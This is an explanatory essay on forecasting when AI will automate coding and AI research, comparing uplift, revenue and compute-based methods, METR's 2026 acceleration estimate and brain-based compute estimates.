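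An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus one and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder:

(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

That gives May 2028. All three inputs are partly guesswork. For the current value, Kokotajlo had a METR study and a survey of Anthropic's employees. The study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The survey put the uplift at 4, but an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

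The doubling time comes from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, so uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That implies a doubling every two months. The model in the later survey was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

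Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The dates span two and a half years, much less than the two-decade difference that one setting makes in the task-length method. The end value matters least, because going from 20 to 32 takes less than one more doubling. The full model adds details such as changes in the growth of compute, and the AI Futures Project reports that it gives similar results.

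### Revenue, and how far the methods agree

For the third anchor, the forecasters relate the leading AI company's yearly revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They have to guess how much revenue a company that has just built an automated coder would earn, and they extend the relation to that amount.

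A cruder version, from December 2025, extrapolates revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. Starting from $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue reaches $100 trillion after six years, at the end of 2031. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its hardware a company allocates to serving customers, so it can grow for reasons unrelated to what the systems can do. Growth has also levelled off in every earlier technology industry that grew quickly.

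The three anchors gave very similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. Their agreement is only modest evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards dates they already believed.

A fourth method compares events with the group's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, a pace at which the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

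### The forecast of November 2026

The forecasts have changed a lot for a method based on trends. The group's model from the time of *AI 2027* gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder. The December 2025 model moved that milestone to around the end of 2031, mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research, and less because of new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Brendan Halstead gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

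METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted the next change. METR's staff, who had deep access to the company, estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

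All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. By the group's definitions, a superhuman AI researcher is also an automated coder, so these forecasts imply an automated coder by the end of 2027.

Their separate calculations for the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from running the AI Futures Model many times with different settings and keeping only the runs that match the speed-up METR estimated. That speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the forecast relies on a small and unusual group of runs. The latest date comes from extending the uplift that employees report.

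The evidence behind METR's estimate is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that some of the acceleration comes from more computing power for experiments, so AI would account for less of it. But Cotra now reasons from the same observations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

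### Creating a worker and running a million of them

Tom Davidson's 2023 model separates the compute needed to train a system that can do the work, which determines when such systems arrive, from the compute needed to run each copy, which determines how many there will be. According to the December 2025 description, Davidson took the training requirement from the same brain-based method as Cotra. He then divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute must increase to go from automating the first 20% of them to automating all of them. In GATE, a related model by Epoch AI, investment also pays for compute both to train AI systems and to deploy them.

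The AI Futures Model accounts less explicitly for the compute needed to run an AI. Its automated coder must replace the human coders using at most 5% of the company's compute, and its superhuman researcher can use at most 1%. A system that needed more compute to do the work would not count.

To see how much difference the compute needed to run an AI worker makes, suppose a data centre has a million H100 graphics processors. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they perform 10^21 FLOP/s at full speed. The owner employs 2,000 researchers and engineers, and adds as many human-speed AI workers as 5% of the processors can run, each as good as one of the staff.

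More workers do not raise output in proportion, because they share the same machines for experiments. Forethought's example of this, in which unlimited labour raises output at most 32-fold, corresponds to a formula such as

output = (½ L^−0.2 + ½)^−5,

where L is the amount of labour compared with the 2,000 people alone. The results are:

| FLOP/s for each worker | Workers on the whole data centre | Workers on 5% of it | Research output |
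|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 million | 5 million | 12 times |
| 10^15 | 1 million | 50,000 | 4 times |
| 10^17 | 10,000 | 500 | 1.1 times |

The three speeds are the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. Going from the top to the bottom multiplies the number of workers by 10,000 but research output by only about 11. At 10^13 FLOP/s, a company would make more than a decade of progress at its old pace in one year. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the new workers would add little to its research output at first. If more than 500 of its staff were programmers, its system would not qualify as an automated coder at that speed unless each copy did the work of several people.

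That slow start would not last. If better methods cut the compute needed to run a model threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for recent models, an AI worker that needs 10^17 FLOP/s would need only 10^15 about four years later. With AI doing some of the research, that drop could come sooner.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic's scenario, in which the machines used to train a model can then run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. On the data centre in the table, one million copies would have 10^14 FLOP/s for each human-speed worker if they ran at ten times human speed, and 10^13 if they ran at 100 times. The scenario therefore assumes either that each human-speed worker needs an amount of compute towards the low end of the brain estimates or that the data centre is much bigger.

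For language models, a forecaster can estimate the compute needed to run them without reference to the brain. By Cotra's figure, a frontier model writing 100 tokens a second uses 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the data centre could run 25 million copies. The number of tokens a job takes is uncertain. A model that had to write 100 times as many tokens per second to keep up with a person would use 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

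### What the trends can and cannot reach

Task length, uplift and revenue all measure programs that people have managed to build at a cost they were willing to pay. These measures therefore reflect how hard it is to find such programs, which a count of synapses leaves out.

Forecasts based on trends also get tested quickly. METR's estimate contradicted the August forecast within three months, whereas Carlsmith's range for the brain's FLOP/s still spans four orders of magnitude, and developments at AI companies won't narrow it. So far in 2026, most of the forecasts that missed have predicted progress that was too slow. In January, Cotra's median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also finds that his 2025 extrapolations of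 the trend to the end of 2026 were too low.

The trend could still end. Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were quickly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. They can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up most of their training compute. METR may also become unable to measure further progress, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time people on. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

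The more serious objection is that the trends don't cover every ability. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings are about AI doing AI research and give no evidence that the resulting systems will match experts in every other field. Progress in those fields might depend on new data, which takes time to collect however good the researcher is. The objection seems logically sound to me, and it also applies to task length and coding uplift, since both measure software work. Revenue covers more kinds of work, but customers can pay a great deal for a system that does only some of them.

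### What brain estimates can still check

The AI Futures Project credits forecasts based on the brain with a "surprisingly good track record". Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given a 50% chance of it by 2028. Both dates are close to what current trends suggest, though the two men chose them long before there was any trend in task length to extend. But human-level AI has not arrived, so the dates can only be compared with other forecasts. Both men also worked from the brain's operations per second, while the largest training runs now use about 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime.

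A brain estimate, unlike a trend in task length, also helps a forecaster judge how far the compute needed to run an automated researcher might fall. If the first automated researchers took 10^18 FLOP/s each, a forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain would know that a system using a thousandth of the compute is possible, and would expect the number of automated researchers to grow quickly once research turned to reducing the compute each one needs.

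Brain-based compute estimates matter more to people who expect a new kind of algorithm. Byrnes thinks that one gaming card could run a human-level system, but he does not expect language models to reach that level. If he is right, the time horizons of language models can't be used to predict when the new method will arrive, and the method will have no trend of its own until somebody builds it. Kokotajlo considers learning continuously and learning from little data the two most plausible limits of current systems. He thinks these limits may not prevent AI from automating research, and that automated researchers would then soon find the new methods. In that case, the trends could help predict when that search will happen, but an estimate of the compute needed to run the new methods would still have to come from another source.

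If each such worker needed 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's ceiling, the data centre in the table could run ten million of them as soon as the program existed. At full speed, it could also perform a lifetime's worth of computation, 10^24 FLOP by Cotra's figure, in 17 minutes, although a learner that had to take its steps in sequence would need longer. A shortage of computing power would then do little to slow the growth from one working system to millions.
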